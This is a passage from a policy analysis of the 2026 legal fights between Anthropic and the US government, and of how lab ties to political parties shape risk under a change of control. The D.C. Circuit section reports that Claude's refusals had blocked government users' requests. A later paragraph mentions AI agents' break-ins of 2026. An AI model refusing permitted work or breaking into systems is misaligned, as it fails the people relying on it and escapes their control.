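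The government argued in its defence that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The department had accepted the two restrictions for two years while praising Claude, and officials had not mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract, so accepting the term wouldn't have removed the supposed risk.

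Officials also did things that make little sense if they feared sabotage. In February Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

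The technical case for the designation had weakened too. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access or change a model once the department has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government should have heard the company before blacklisting it. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She noted that the government may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

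### The D.C. Circuit's answer

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. He distinguished this from punishing the company for supporting more government regulation of AI.

The majority's strongest argument is about Claude itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values and to refuse some tasks. Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. A commander could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed, without believing that anyone at Anthropic wished the military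 harm.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Every large language model is unpredictable and opaque, as the government conceded in California, so the majority needed Anthropic's stated wish to limit military use to explain why Claude was a special risk.

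Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She had made her general view clear at the hearing, where she used the phrase quoted in the headline of Whitford's (2026) report, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

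The best argument for her side is that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it. Congress put it at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, which suggests hidden and hostile acts, quite different from a supplier openly stating what its product may not do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary, although Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in the earlier law, and presumably meant to cover more than adversaries.

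The two courts read several of the same facts differently:

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | President's ban, Hegseth's directive, section 3252 designation | Exclusion from the department's supply chain under section 4713 |
| Claude's refusals | A health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | The refusals show that Claude may not perform as the government needs |
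| Question about a military operation | One executive made a remark, and Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection | The dispute left the department unsure of Claude |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the government acted | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Main reason for the action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

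### Which account fits better

The order of events is some evidence against retaliation. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by signing. An official who mainly wanted to punish a critic would have had little reason to offer that option. But Amodei's essay, his interview and press accounts of the talks had all appeared by then, so the threat could still have been a response to publicity. Michael's memo suggests both motives, since it lists the contract terms as well as Anthropic's conduct in the press.

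When officials have two motives, the *Mt. Healthy* defence decides the case, and it may succeed for some measures and fail for others. The department would probably have removed Claude from its own systems over the contract term alone, since Hegseth had required that term in every AI contract since January. But a disagreement about military contracts gave the government no reason to stop the arts agency from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it for unrelated work. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

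On this view the rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit judged the measure with the best ordinary explanation, while Lin also judged the two measures that went furthest beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs. The rulings do conflict over the designation itself. The department could have ended its contracts without calling an American company a security risk. Its lawyers said it needed the designation to keep Claude out of subcontractors' work as well. Lin replied that Michael had not given this reason in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed sufficient to deal with subcontractors.

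The courts also disagreed about which speech mattered. Katsas denied that the department had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. Lin's finding rested on the company's public criticism of how the department wanted to use AI. A department could resent such criticism from a supplier even if it were indifferent to the supplier's views on regulation.

Lin's ruling may protect labs less in future than it protected Anthropic. She distinguished the case from one in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, had upheld an executive order against a retaliation claim. In that case, hostile remarks appeared only in talking points that accompanied the order, and the order itself had a legitimate security basis. Trump and Hegseth put their hostility into the directives themselves. More careful officials could take similar action and leave a lab with much less evidence of retaliation.

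If the D.C. Circuit majority is right, the government didn't retaliate, but a lab can still lose its place in the defence supply chain for keeping a usage restriction. Anthropic kept both of its restrictions. Safety commitments can therefore come under pressure from a customer's ordinary demands, even when the customer has no wish to punish a lab for its politics.

### Where the litigation stands

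On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The 2018 law allows the government to delay these steps for urgent national security reasons, so part of the dispute is whether three months of emails and a deadline set by Hegseth himself amounted to an emergency.

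By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction went to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

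For now, Anthropic has legal protection against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests other contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. That caution would be reasonable even on the D.C. Circuit's account of the facts, because a company can't know in advance which court will judge its motives and the government's.

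### The export controls of June 2026

The government's next action against Anthropic is harder to classify. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not offer them again until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a system in which labs need the government's permission in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

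The case for the controls rested on security. Governments use export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and the administration was already worried that Mythos could help hackers. Anthropic evidently took this danger seriously too. Lin records that the company briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving outsiders access, and first offered the model for defensive work.

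The order's timing and OpenAI's milder treatment are grounds for suspecting a political motive. The order came fifteen weeks after the president had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and while the company was suing his administration, which is a protected activity. OpenAI was only asked that June to delay GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, which does more damage than a delay.

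However, the restriction on OpenAI is also the best evidence against that motive. OpenAI's president was the largest donor to Trump's super PAC in 2025, so an administration using security to reward friends had little reason to hold back his company's model. Even Sacks objected to holding back the labs' models. Relations with Anthropic had also improved since February, and in April Amodei and senior White House officials held what the company called productive talks. The controls lasted only nineteen days, whereas Trump and Hegseth had presented their February measures as permanent.

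Under the *Mt. Healthy* test, Anthropic could easily show protected activity and serious harm. It would struggle to show that its speech or its lawsuit was a substantial motive, and the government could point to OpenAI as evidence that it would have acted anyway. Anthropic would also lack some arguments that worked in California, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules that let judges examine an agency's reasoning. A lab would therefore have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

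A neutral lab with equally capable models would probably still have faced some delay, because its models would have been just as useful to hackers and the administration restricted labs on both sides of its quarrels. It might have been treated more gently, for example with a request before release instead of an order afterwards. This is uncertain, because there were only two companies to compare, and their models may have differed in how dangerous they were or how far the release had gone. On this evidence, the government acted in June for security reasons, though hostility towards Anthropic may partly explain how it acted.

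### Party politics or control of a military tool

The Pentagon dispute began as a disagreement about who controls a military tool. The department wanted to decide how to use Claude within the law, and Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses even if they were legal. Hegseth told the company in February that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the department. A Democratic secretary of war could easily feel the same about a supplier that kept some control over a weapon after selling it.

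The dispute nevertheless took place amid partisan criticism of Anthropic. Sacks and Musk had called the company an ally of the Democrats in October 2025, the same autumn the department made its demand. In Lin's account, the private negotiations were about surveillance, weapons and contract language. Party labels became prominent after the talks had failed in public. Trump called the company "Radical Left" twice in one post, and a government purchasing agency praised him for rejecting attempts to "politicize" national security work. A headline displayed in the middle of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* referred to Anthropic's "Democratic ties". Hegseth's own post instead attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has long influenced work on AI safety.

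In an internal memo of 27 February, which later leaked, Amodei told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping to its restrictions. Only the first reason is partisan. The memo is weak evidence of the officials' motives, because Amodei was guessing at them during a bitter dispute.

Neither court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its party affiliation. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticism, and left open whether it had also discriminated against the company's viewpoint. The D.C. Circuit found a dispute over a contract term. The judges also did not divide neatly by party. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But Henderson is also a Republican appointee, as Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic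 AI tech* (2026) noted when the three ruled together in April. Anthropic's supporters in court included the libertarian Cato Institute and retired senior military officers.

The party label probably made the punishment larger, even if it didn't start the dispute. A lab with the same two restrictions and allies in the White House would still have had to negotiate over "any lawful use", and might well have lost its contract. But the president seems much less likely to have ordered every civilian agency to drop that lab's products as well.

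OpenAI provides the closest test of whether this was retaliation, because the department accepted OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and kept it as a supplier. But OpenAI had tied its limits to existing law, whereas Michael objected that Anthropic's went beyond the law. That difference in terms is enough to explain why OpenAI got a contract and Anthropic didn't, but not why the president wanted Anthropic out of the rest of the government.

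## What a change of control does to a lab's position

Everything the government did to Anthropic in 2026 happened under one president. The argument about partisan alignment also depends on the claim that when the other party takes over, the labs that did well under the old government become the ones at risk. If so, a lab that attaches itself to the ruling party is betting on future elections. Simple arithmetic shows when that bet is worth making.

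### The bet in money

Suppose a lab aligned with one party gains *b* in each four-year term when that party governs, for example through contracts or quicker approvals, and loses *c* in each term when the other party does. A neutral lab loses *n* in every term, because it gets no favours and sometimes suffers for lacking political allies. For illustration, let b = 10, c = 30 and n = 2. Nobody has measured these effects for AI labs, though researchers have looked for similar ones in federal contracts after Congress changed hands in 1994. The loss is larger than the gain because a government can also hurt a company's business with others. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth.

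The ally governs now, and each party has an even chance of winning each of the T terms after that. The aligned lab gains 10 now. In a later term it can expect half of 10 minus half of 30, which is a loss of 10. The neutral lab loses 2 now and 2 in every later term. Alignment's lead over neutrality is therefore:

(10 − 10T) − (−2 − 2T) = 12 − 8T

With one later term, alignment is ahead by 4. With two, it is behind by 4, and every further term costs it another 8.

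An executive who expects to leave within a few years can therefore rationally choose partisan alignment, even though it leaves the company worse off in the end. So can a lab that has to raise money before the next presidential election. Impatience has the same effect. If an executive values each term at only 60 per cent of the one before, the losses from an endless series of later terms add up to 8 × (0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 12, which exactly cancels the early lead. This is a discount of about 12 per cent a year over a four-year term, and anyone who discounts the future more steeply should prefer alignment however many elections lie ahead.

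The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the aligned lab loses 14 instead of 30 in a hostile term, it expects to lose 2 in each later term, the same as the neutral lab, so it keeps its lead of 12. Even with a loss of 30, alignment does better than neutrality in later terms if the ally has more than a 70 per cent chance of winning each one. A neutral lab loses little only if governments leave neutral companies mostly alone. If every president treated companies that were not allies as enemies, the neutral lab's loss per term, n, might be 10, and the aligned lab would again never lose its lead.

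A lab may also try to reduce c by switching sides when power changes hands. According to Raw Story's *Trump's corporate allies are digging an escape tunnel* (2026), lobbyists were racing in November to win over the incoming Democratic majority without provoking Trump. If Democrats accept companies that court them late, a lab would do best to court each government in turn. Leicht, however, expected parties to remember who served the other side.

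### The bet with a safety commitment

A lab can gain financially overall and still lose its safety commitments. Let f be the probability that a commitment survives a friendly term, and s the probability that it survives a hostile one. If each term is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and one term's result doesn't affect the next, the commitment survives T terms with probability ((f + s)/2)^T.

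If f = 1, so that an ally never threatens the commitment, and s = 0.7, the commitment has a 0.85 chance of surviving one term and a 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, chance of surviving five terms (twenty years). If a neutral lab's commitment has a 0.95 chance of surviving each term, its chance of surviving all five is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

But f = 1 is optimistic, because an ally can also ask a lab to relax its rules. The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" from all its AI suppliers, whatever their politics. A lab that depends on the president's goodwill has more to lose by refusing such a request than one that expects no favours. A friendly government can also ask for more caution, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The table shows how far the odds fall if friendship with the government sometimes works against the commitment.

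| Lab | f | s | Chance per term | Chance over five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, ally never threatens the commitment | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Aligned, ally sometimes does | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Aligned, ally often does | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Neutral | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

If f is 0.9, the aligned lab can't do better than the neutral one even if hostile governments never weaken the commitment, because (0.9 + 1)/2 is 0.95.

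Money and safety can conflict even over short periods. With an ally in power now and one more term to come, aligning was worth 4 more in money than staying neutral. If f = 1 and s = 0.7, the aligned lab's commitment survives both terms with probability 0.85, compared with about 0.90 for the neutral lab. An executive who looked only at income would align the lab, perhaps without noticing that this made the commitment less likely to survive.

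This depends mostly on the 0.95 assumed for the neutral lab. If neutral labs also had only a 0.85 chance per term, neutrality would give no protection. The D.C. Circuit majority's account of the Anthropic dispute involves no political motive, which is a reason to worry that neutral labs are no safer. The value of s is just as uncertain. Anthropic kept both of its restrictions through a very hostile year, so a determined lab might have an s close to 1 and lose business rather than drop its restrictions.

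Partisan alignment makes the most difference to commitments that a lab can drop by itself or that a government customer must agree to, and the least to legal duties such as those in SB 53.

### When each party spares the other's friends

So far c has been fixed, but politicians decide how severely to punish the other side's allies. They may hold back because they expect to lose power one day and want their own allies spared. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2001) worked out when such restraint can last between two groups that can each overturn the other's government programmes.

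In each period, one of two groups wins power, and group A wins with probability γ. The winner puts its own programme in place and decides whether to overturn the loser's. A group gets 1 if only its own programme stands, 0 if only its rival's does, and β if both do. It values each period at δ times the one before. Each group leaves its rival's programme in place as long as the rival has always done the same. After a single breach, it overturns everything it can from then on.

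If A overturns B's programme, it gets 1 now and an average of γ in every later period, because from then on only the winner's programme stands. That comes to 1 + δγ/(1 − δ). If both sides keep showing restraint, A gets β in every period, which comes to β/(1 − δ). A therefore spares its rival only if:

β > 1 − δ + δγ

B's condition is the same with 1 − γ in place of γ. The group that usually wins has less to fear from a breakdown, so its condition is harder to meet. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when elections are close. For example, if δ = 0.8, restraint can last when β is above 0.6 if the groups have even odds, but β has to be above 0.84 if one group wins 80 per cent of the time.

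American tariffs are one of the examples in the paper. Republicans held both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in only five. Tariffs mostly rose when Republicans had full control and fell when Democrats did, though Republicans lowered them in 1909. De Figueiredo argues that Republicans won too often to need a compromise. The tariffs are weak evidence for this, because two parties that disagreed about trade might have reversed each other's policies even if each had been equally likely to win.

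The same reasoning can apply to companies if each party, when in power, chooses whether to spare firms friendly to the other. β is then how much a party gains when both parties' friendly firms are safe, compared with when only its own are. Restraint can last only if β is more than a half, so stability must bring some benefit that the parties can share. One plausible benefit is that companies invest more when they don't have to fear the next election.

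Parties may also compromise over a fixed prize. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, modelled two parties that divide a prize of the same size in every period, with the party in power choosing the split. That party can leave the opposition a share because it expects similar treatment when it loses power. This makes sense if both parties prefer a steady share to a gamble between everything and nothing. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took power. The economists also found that supermajority rules, which are meant to limit the ruling party, can reduce compromise.

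De Figueiredo reached a related result for divided government. If changing a policy requires control of several institutions, the existing policy survives whenever control is split. This helps the side that usually wins and gives it even less reason to compromise. So America's checks and balances may protect a company from sudden changes without making either party more moderate when it has full control.

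Restraint can also break down when politicians expect to retire soon, because they care less about what happens to their party's friends later, just as departing executives care less about their companies. But greater patience doesn't always help. In *On Dynamic Compromise*, Bowen and Zahran (2009) found a compromise among legislators that holds only when they discount the future neither too little nor too much, and only if a move to unequal shares permanently ends compromise.

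Decisions with lasting effects are another problem. According to *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, close competition helps parties agree on moderate spending, but can break that agreement if governments can borrow. Borrowing lets a government benefit now and leave its successor with the debt. Approving a merger is similar in that the next government inherits a larger company and can't easily undo the deal.

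The model assumes that everyone can see when someone has broken the truce, and this is the assumption that fits American politics worst. In the model, a group either overturns a programme or it doesn't. But a government that sues a company or cancels its contract can always describe this as ordinary law enforcement or purchasing, and its supporters may sincerely agree. Each party can then believe that the other broke the truce first. Even the two courts that examined the Anthropic dispute disagreed about whether the government had retaliated.

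Companies also affect the truce between the parties. When both parties show restraint, c is small, so alignment becomes more attractive and more companies court the president. The favours they receive then give the opposition a reason to end the restraint those companies were relying on.

### Warnings to companies that courted Trump

Some Democrats have told companies directly that c will be large. In December 2025, Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ayanna Pressley wrote to the board of Warner Bros. Discovery, a media company that Paramount was trying to buy. Paramount's owners, the Ellison family, were on good terms with Trump. The representatives warned that future Congresses would review the administration's decisions and "may recommend that regulators push for divestitures" (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Democrats warn their party may try to unravel any Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery*,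 2025).

The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego told Semafor that once his party held power, its message to companies that had courted Trump to get mergers approved would be "we're going to break up your companies". According to Griffing's *Senate Dem Threatens Companies Courting Trump’s Favor for Mergers*, he added that investors would be angry and that the chief executives would probably lose their jobs. He later wrote that he wanted the experience to be painful enough to make chief executives "flinch" for generations. His colleague Chris Murphy also promised to break up the media conglomerates.

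Gallego was trying to sway executives with short horizons, who care little about a loss to the company in 2029 but a great deal about losing their own jobs. The threat works only if they expect to still be at the company then. According to the report on the Liccardo and Pressley letter, many Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders would probably be gone before any Democratic regulator could break up the merged company. They could take the offered price and leave the risk of a breakup to others.

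Gallego was also threatening a break-up, which Congress can't carry out alone. It would need regulators and courts, and Trump controls the regulators until January 2029. If the Democrats lose the next presidential election, the break-up may never happen. An executive who heard the threat in 2026 might therefore take it less seriously because of both the delay and that uncertainty.

Democrats also disagree about "how hard to go after companies that courted the White House" (Mathis, 2026, *Will business leaders face a backlash after the midterms?*). Tani (2026), in *Democrats seek to scrutinize Paramount-WBD deal*, describes some Democrats as "hellbent on punishing companies that were too friendly to Trump". That is a reporter's judgement, but it shows how an executive who follows the news might estimate c.

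### The investigations planned for 2027

From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. This is only a partial change of control, because Trump can keep doing favours for his allies in business while Congress questions them about those favours. A company close to him may therefore get most of b while bearing part of c. It may not get much help with c, since many of the companies that courted Trump doubted that he would protect them, according to Raw Story's *‘People are terrified’* (2026).

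*Corporate America's Trump trap* (Basu, 2026) reported on 30 October, before the election, that Democrats were planning "a barrage of subpoenas" for executives who had befriended Trump. On 18 November Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, sent twelve notices telling recipients to keep records that might be relevant. The notices covered alleged conflicts of interest in the Trump family, corporate conduct, immigration enforcement and the handling of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Stevenson (2026) points out in *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* that such notices do not establish wrongdoing.

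AI companies appear under several headings in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), which tracks lawmakers' stated plans. The headings include AI companies and policy, Nvidia and chips, data centres, ties between the White House and industry, and Musk's companies. The last two best fit the idea of partisan targeting because they concern the president's allies. The others would interest many lawmakers regardless of AI executives' ties to Trump.

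Musk's xAI is the frontier lab most exposed to a change of control. In October, Garcia and Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked Trump to preserve his chatbot conversations because they wanted to know whether xAI's Grok had influenced White House policy. Their request followed news that Trump had spent hours at a December 2025 meeting, with Musk present, asking Grok about his presidency and legacy (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). House Democrats also plan to look into Trump's use of Grok in planning the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in *Democrats Will be ‘Aggressive’ Investigating Trump’s Broligarchs* (Jones, 2026).

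These inquiries have a public purpose that doesn't depend on Musk's politics. A president who plans a military operation with a chatbot raises questions about accuracy and secrecy, whichever company made it. Garcia and Raskin also asked for Trump's conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, although they can hardly have seen Anthropic as his ally. But they singled out Grok's influence, and the Oval Office meeting gave them a reason to. One would expect the same conduct from an honest inquiry and from a partisan one that had found a good opportunity.

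The plans extend well beyond the labs. Jones's openly partisan newsletter also mentions Apple, for hosting apps used in immigration enforcement, and Meta, for asking local governments to sign secrecy agreements about data centres. The Guardian, quoted in Political Wire's *Oligarchs Face Fierce Scrutiny in New Congress* (2026), reported that both chambers planned to examine how President Trump and several of his billionaire allies in technology and crypto had benefited from his way of governing.

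So far, the Democrats have issued warnings and requests to keep records. No lab has lost a contract or a merger because of them, so the present change of control supports the claim about expected punishment much better than the claim about actual punishment.

### Nvidia and its chief executive

Nvidia is the dominant maker of AI chips, not a lab, but its recent history shows what a president can do for an ally and what the ally may give in return. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Eleven days later, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

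Trump had pushed for this, writing on Sunday 22 November that reinstating Huang would be best for the company and the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). He also telephoned a board meeting to argue for Huang, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. At Trump's request, Vice President JD Vance spoke to Huang and worked to get the board assurances that the administration did not see Huang as a security threat and that he was not facing criminal charges. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) adds that a committee of Nvidia's independent directors was still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang.

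For an executive, this is about as large as b can get. Huang regained his job, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 per cent in a day. The board acknowledged that it had relied on input from senior officials. PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress as lawmakers move forward* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the directors had done "what we wanted them to do".

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker of the House, immediately promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Huang of breaking export-control law by sending advanced chips to China. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Garcia objected that a president who had invested in a company should have no part in its board's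 decisions.

Republicans complained as well as Democrats, so this looks less like a party preparing to punish a friend of the president. Senator John Curtis of Utah asked who in the government had advised the board and what they had told it. Mollman's *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return* also names Senator John Cornyn and Representatives Don Bacon and Bill Huizenga among the critics. On 1 December Huang answered questions from House committees for nearly twelve hours behind closed doors, and Republican chairmen then questioned his credibility (Williams, 2026, *Republicans Break With Trump Over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*).

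Republicans had little partisan reason to embarrass Huang, who was Trump's friend. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Sen. John Curtis demands answers on government’s role in Nvidia CEO reinstatement* (2026) reports that some had worried for months about Huang's dealings with China, and that the criticism came weeks after the party's heavy election losses. Some of these Republicans may have wanted to distance themselves from an unpopular president. Even so, their questions about chips and foreign intelligence had an obvious security basis, and Congress was examining Nvidia before the board reinstated Huang.

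The Nvidia affair therefore gives little support to the claim that a change of control by itself makes a company a target. Nvidia would have faced an inquiry in 2027 even if the Republicans had kept Congress, though perhaps a gentler one. The affair does show that a president's help can itself create liabilities. Because Trump intervened, the board now has to explain to both parties how it made its decision.

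The change of control may still affect the inquiry. Republican chairmen have so far asked mainly about chips reaching China and the company's security. In January, Democratic chairs can widen the inquiry to Trump's investments and his influence on the board. If Republicans continue to support it, the inquiry will be hard to dismiss as partisan. If they drop out, it may be because Democrats turned a security inquiry into an attack on the president, or because Republicans went back to protecting him once the questions came closer to him.

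### Telling an inquiry into corruption from retaliation

Democrats reply that investigating corruption is not retaliation. In December 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Dave Min and nine other Democrats wrote to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and two other companies about their gifts to Trump's ballroom. All seven had something to gain or fear from federal regulators. The lawmakers raised the possibility of a "quid-pro-quo", a gift in exchange for a favour, and pointed out that a donation meant to influence a government decision could break federal bribery law. They wrote that antitrust decisions should rest "on the merits rather than political favors". Nvidia answered that its support for the country was independent of any business interest, according to *Democrats question tech giants on Trump ballroom donations, antitrust concerns* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2025).

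This reply is sound but incomplete. Officials should investigate a company that buys a favourable decision, whichever president sold it. A rule against investigating the last government's friends would let companies avoid investigation by befriending whichever government is in power. Such inquiries could also help neutral labs by making it riskier for their rivals to seek favours.

Some of the Democrats' statements are easier to defend than others. Warren and Min asked companies why they had given money and whether they had discussed antitrust cases with officials. Gallego announced a punishment for a whole group of companies before anyone had investigated. Being friendly to a president is legal, and so is giving money without getting anything in return. A politician who would break up a company for either reason is retaliating, even if the company is also too large.

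Motives in the Warner Bros. Discovery case were mixed. Murphy and Warren considered Netflix's rival bid anticompetitive too, though Netflix lacked Paramount's ties to Trump, which suggests they object to large media mergers in general. The Republican Senate leader, John Thune, also wanted the Justice Department to examine Paramount's offer closely. But Democrats' hostility towards Paramount came partly from its owners' efforts to please Trump, and Liccardo and Pressley directed their warning about divestitures at Paramount's bid.

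Nobody can rerun 2027 with different donors to apply the *Mt. Healthy* test, but several comparisons would help. Some companies gave to Trump's projects and received nothing in return, while others received favours without giving. Investigators looking for corruption should soon lose interest in the companies that got nothing, and should pursue suspicious favours even when the company had no party ties. Investigators looking for political enemies would keep pursuing the donors that got nothing and ignore suspicious favours to companies without party ties.

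Timing can also help show whether a case is punishment for political gifts. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 and Amazon in 2023, long before either gave to the ballroom, so those cases can't be punishment for the gifts. A case would deserve more suspicion if it began soon after a change of control and relied on facts that officials had known for years. So would an inquiry that ended when a company hired Democratic lobbyists or started giving to Democratic candidates, because a change of allegiance doesn't undo a past bribe.

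The clearest test would be similar conduct by companies with different political reputations. The AI agents' break-ins of 2026 provide one, because they involved both OpenAI, whose president had backed Trump, and Anthropic, which Trump had attacked. If Democratic committees question both labs about the break-ins in proportion to the damage, they are probably doing ordinary oversight. If they summon only OpenAI's executives, and the seriousness of the incidents can't explain the difference, that would be strong evidence that party allegiance had decided whom to investigate.

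## Evidence from defence contracting

Such comparisons are hard to make with a handful of labs and one change of president, but federal contractors have a much longer record. Thousands of companies sell to the US government, which publishes what it pays them, so researchers can check which companies gained or lost business after an election. The Department of Defense is a very large buyer, though most of the studies cover the whole government.

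### When Congress changed hands

In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress while Bill Clinton, a Democrat, remained president. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, used this election to test whether procurement contracts follow party ties. They classified the boards of publicly traded American companies by the party connections of directors such as former politicians and senior officials, then compared the companies' contracts before and after the election. Companies connected to the Republicans won significantly more after the election, and companies connected to the Democrats won significantly less. The economists describe both changes as large, and the pattern held after they controlled for industry and several other company characteristics.

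The same economists had earlier found signs that investors expect party ties to matter. On 12 December 2000, the Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount, which made George W. Bush president. The next day, shares in companies tied to the Democrats fell 1.63 per cent and shares in companies tied to the Republicans rose 0.32 per cent, according to PLANSPONSOR. One day's prices can't show whether investors expected favours or just different policies.

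In January 2027 the Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, will take over Congress under a Republican president. The 1994 election is a close precedent, and it suggests that a lab tied to the president's party could lose federal business even while that president runs the agencies. Congress can influence contracts through spending bills and direct appeals. *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting* (Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs, 2022) cites interviews in which officials described letters from members of Congress asking for fair treatment of a particular bidder.

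However, the study is weak evidence of punishment. A company that loses contracts when its friends lose power may only have lost their help. In terms of the earlier bet, it has lost the gain *b* but has not necessarily incurred the cost *c*. A new majority may also want to buy different things, and controls for industry only partly account for this, because two aerospace companies can make very different products.

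The 2006 election provides clearer evidence that partisan alignment can hurt a company. After the Democrats won Congress that year, Representative Henry Waxman held more than a hundred oversight hearings and investigated contractors heavily, including the security company Blackwater and firms rebuilding Iraq. He had good reasons to investigate, since Blackwater's guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in September 2007. But the contractors had worked for the Bush administration for years before a hostile Congress questioned them this closely. Before the 2026 midterms, Jenner & Block's *Post-Midterm Election Preparation For Government Contractors* warned that companies working on Trump's priorities might face similar scrutiny in 2027 if the Democrats won.

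### Agencies full of political appointees

A president who wants to steer contracts needs help inside the agencies. In *Partisan Procurement*, Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis (2020) expected political appointees to help more readily than career civil servants. Federal law requires open competition by default, but officials can avoid it if only one company can supply what they need, if the need is urgent, or if national security is at stake. They can also hold a formally open contest but write the specifications so narrowly that only one company bids.

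A working-paper version, *Agency Design, Favoritism and Procurement in the United States*, examines almost 550,000 federal contracts from 2003 to 2015, each worth more than $150,000. About 35 per cent combined a non-competitive procedure with a single bidder. The table shows how likely this combination was in different parts of the government, after adjusting for contract size and type, state, agency size and other factors.

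| Part of the government | Chance of a non-competitive procedure and a single bid |
|---|---|
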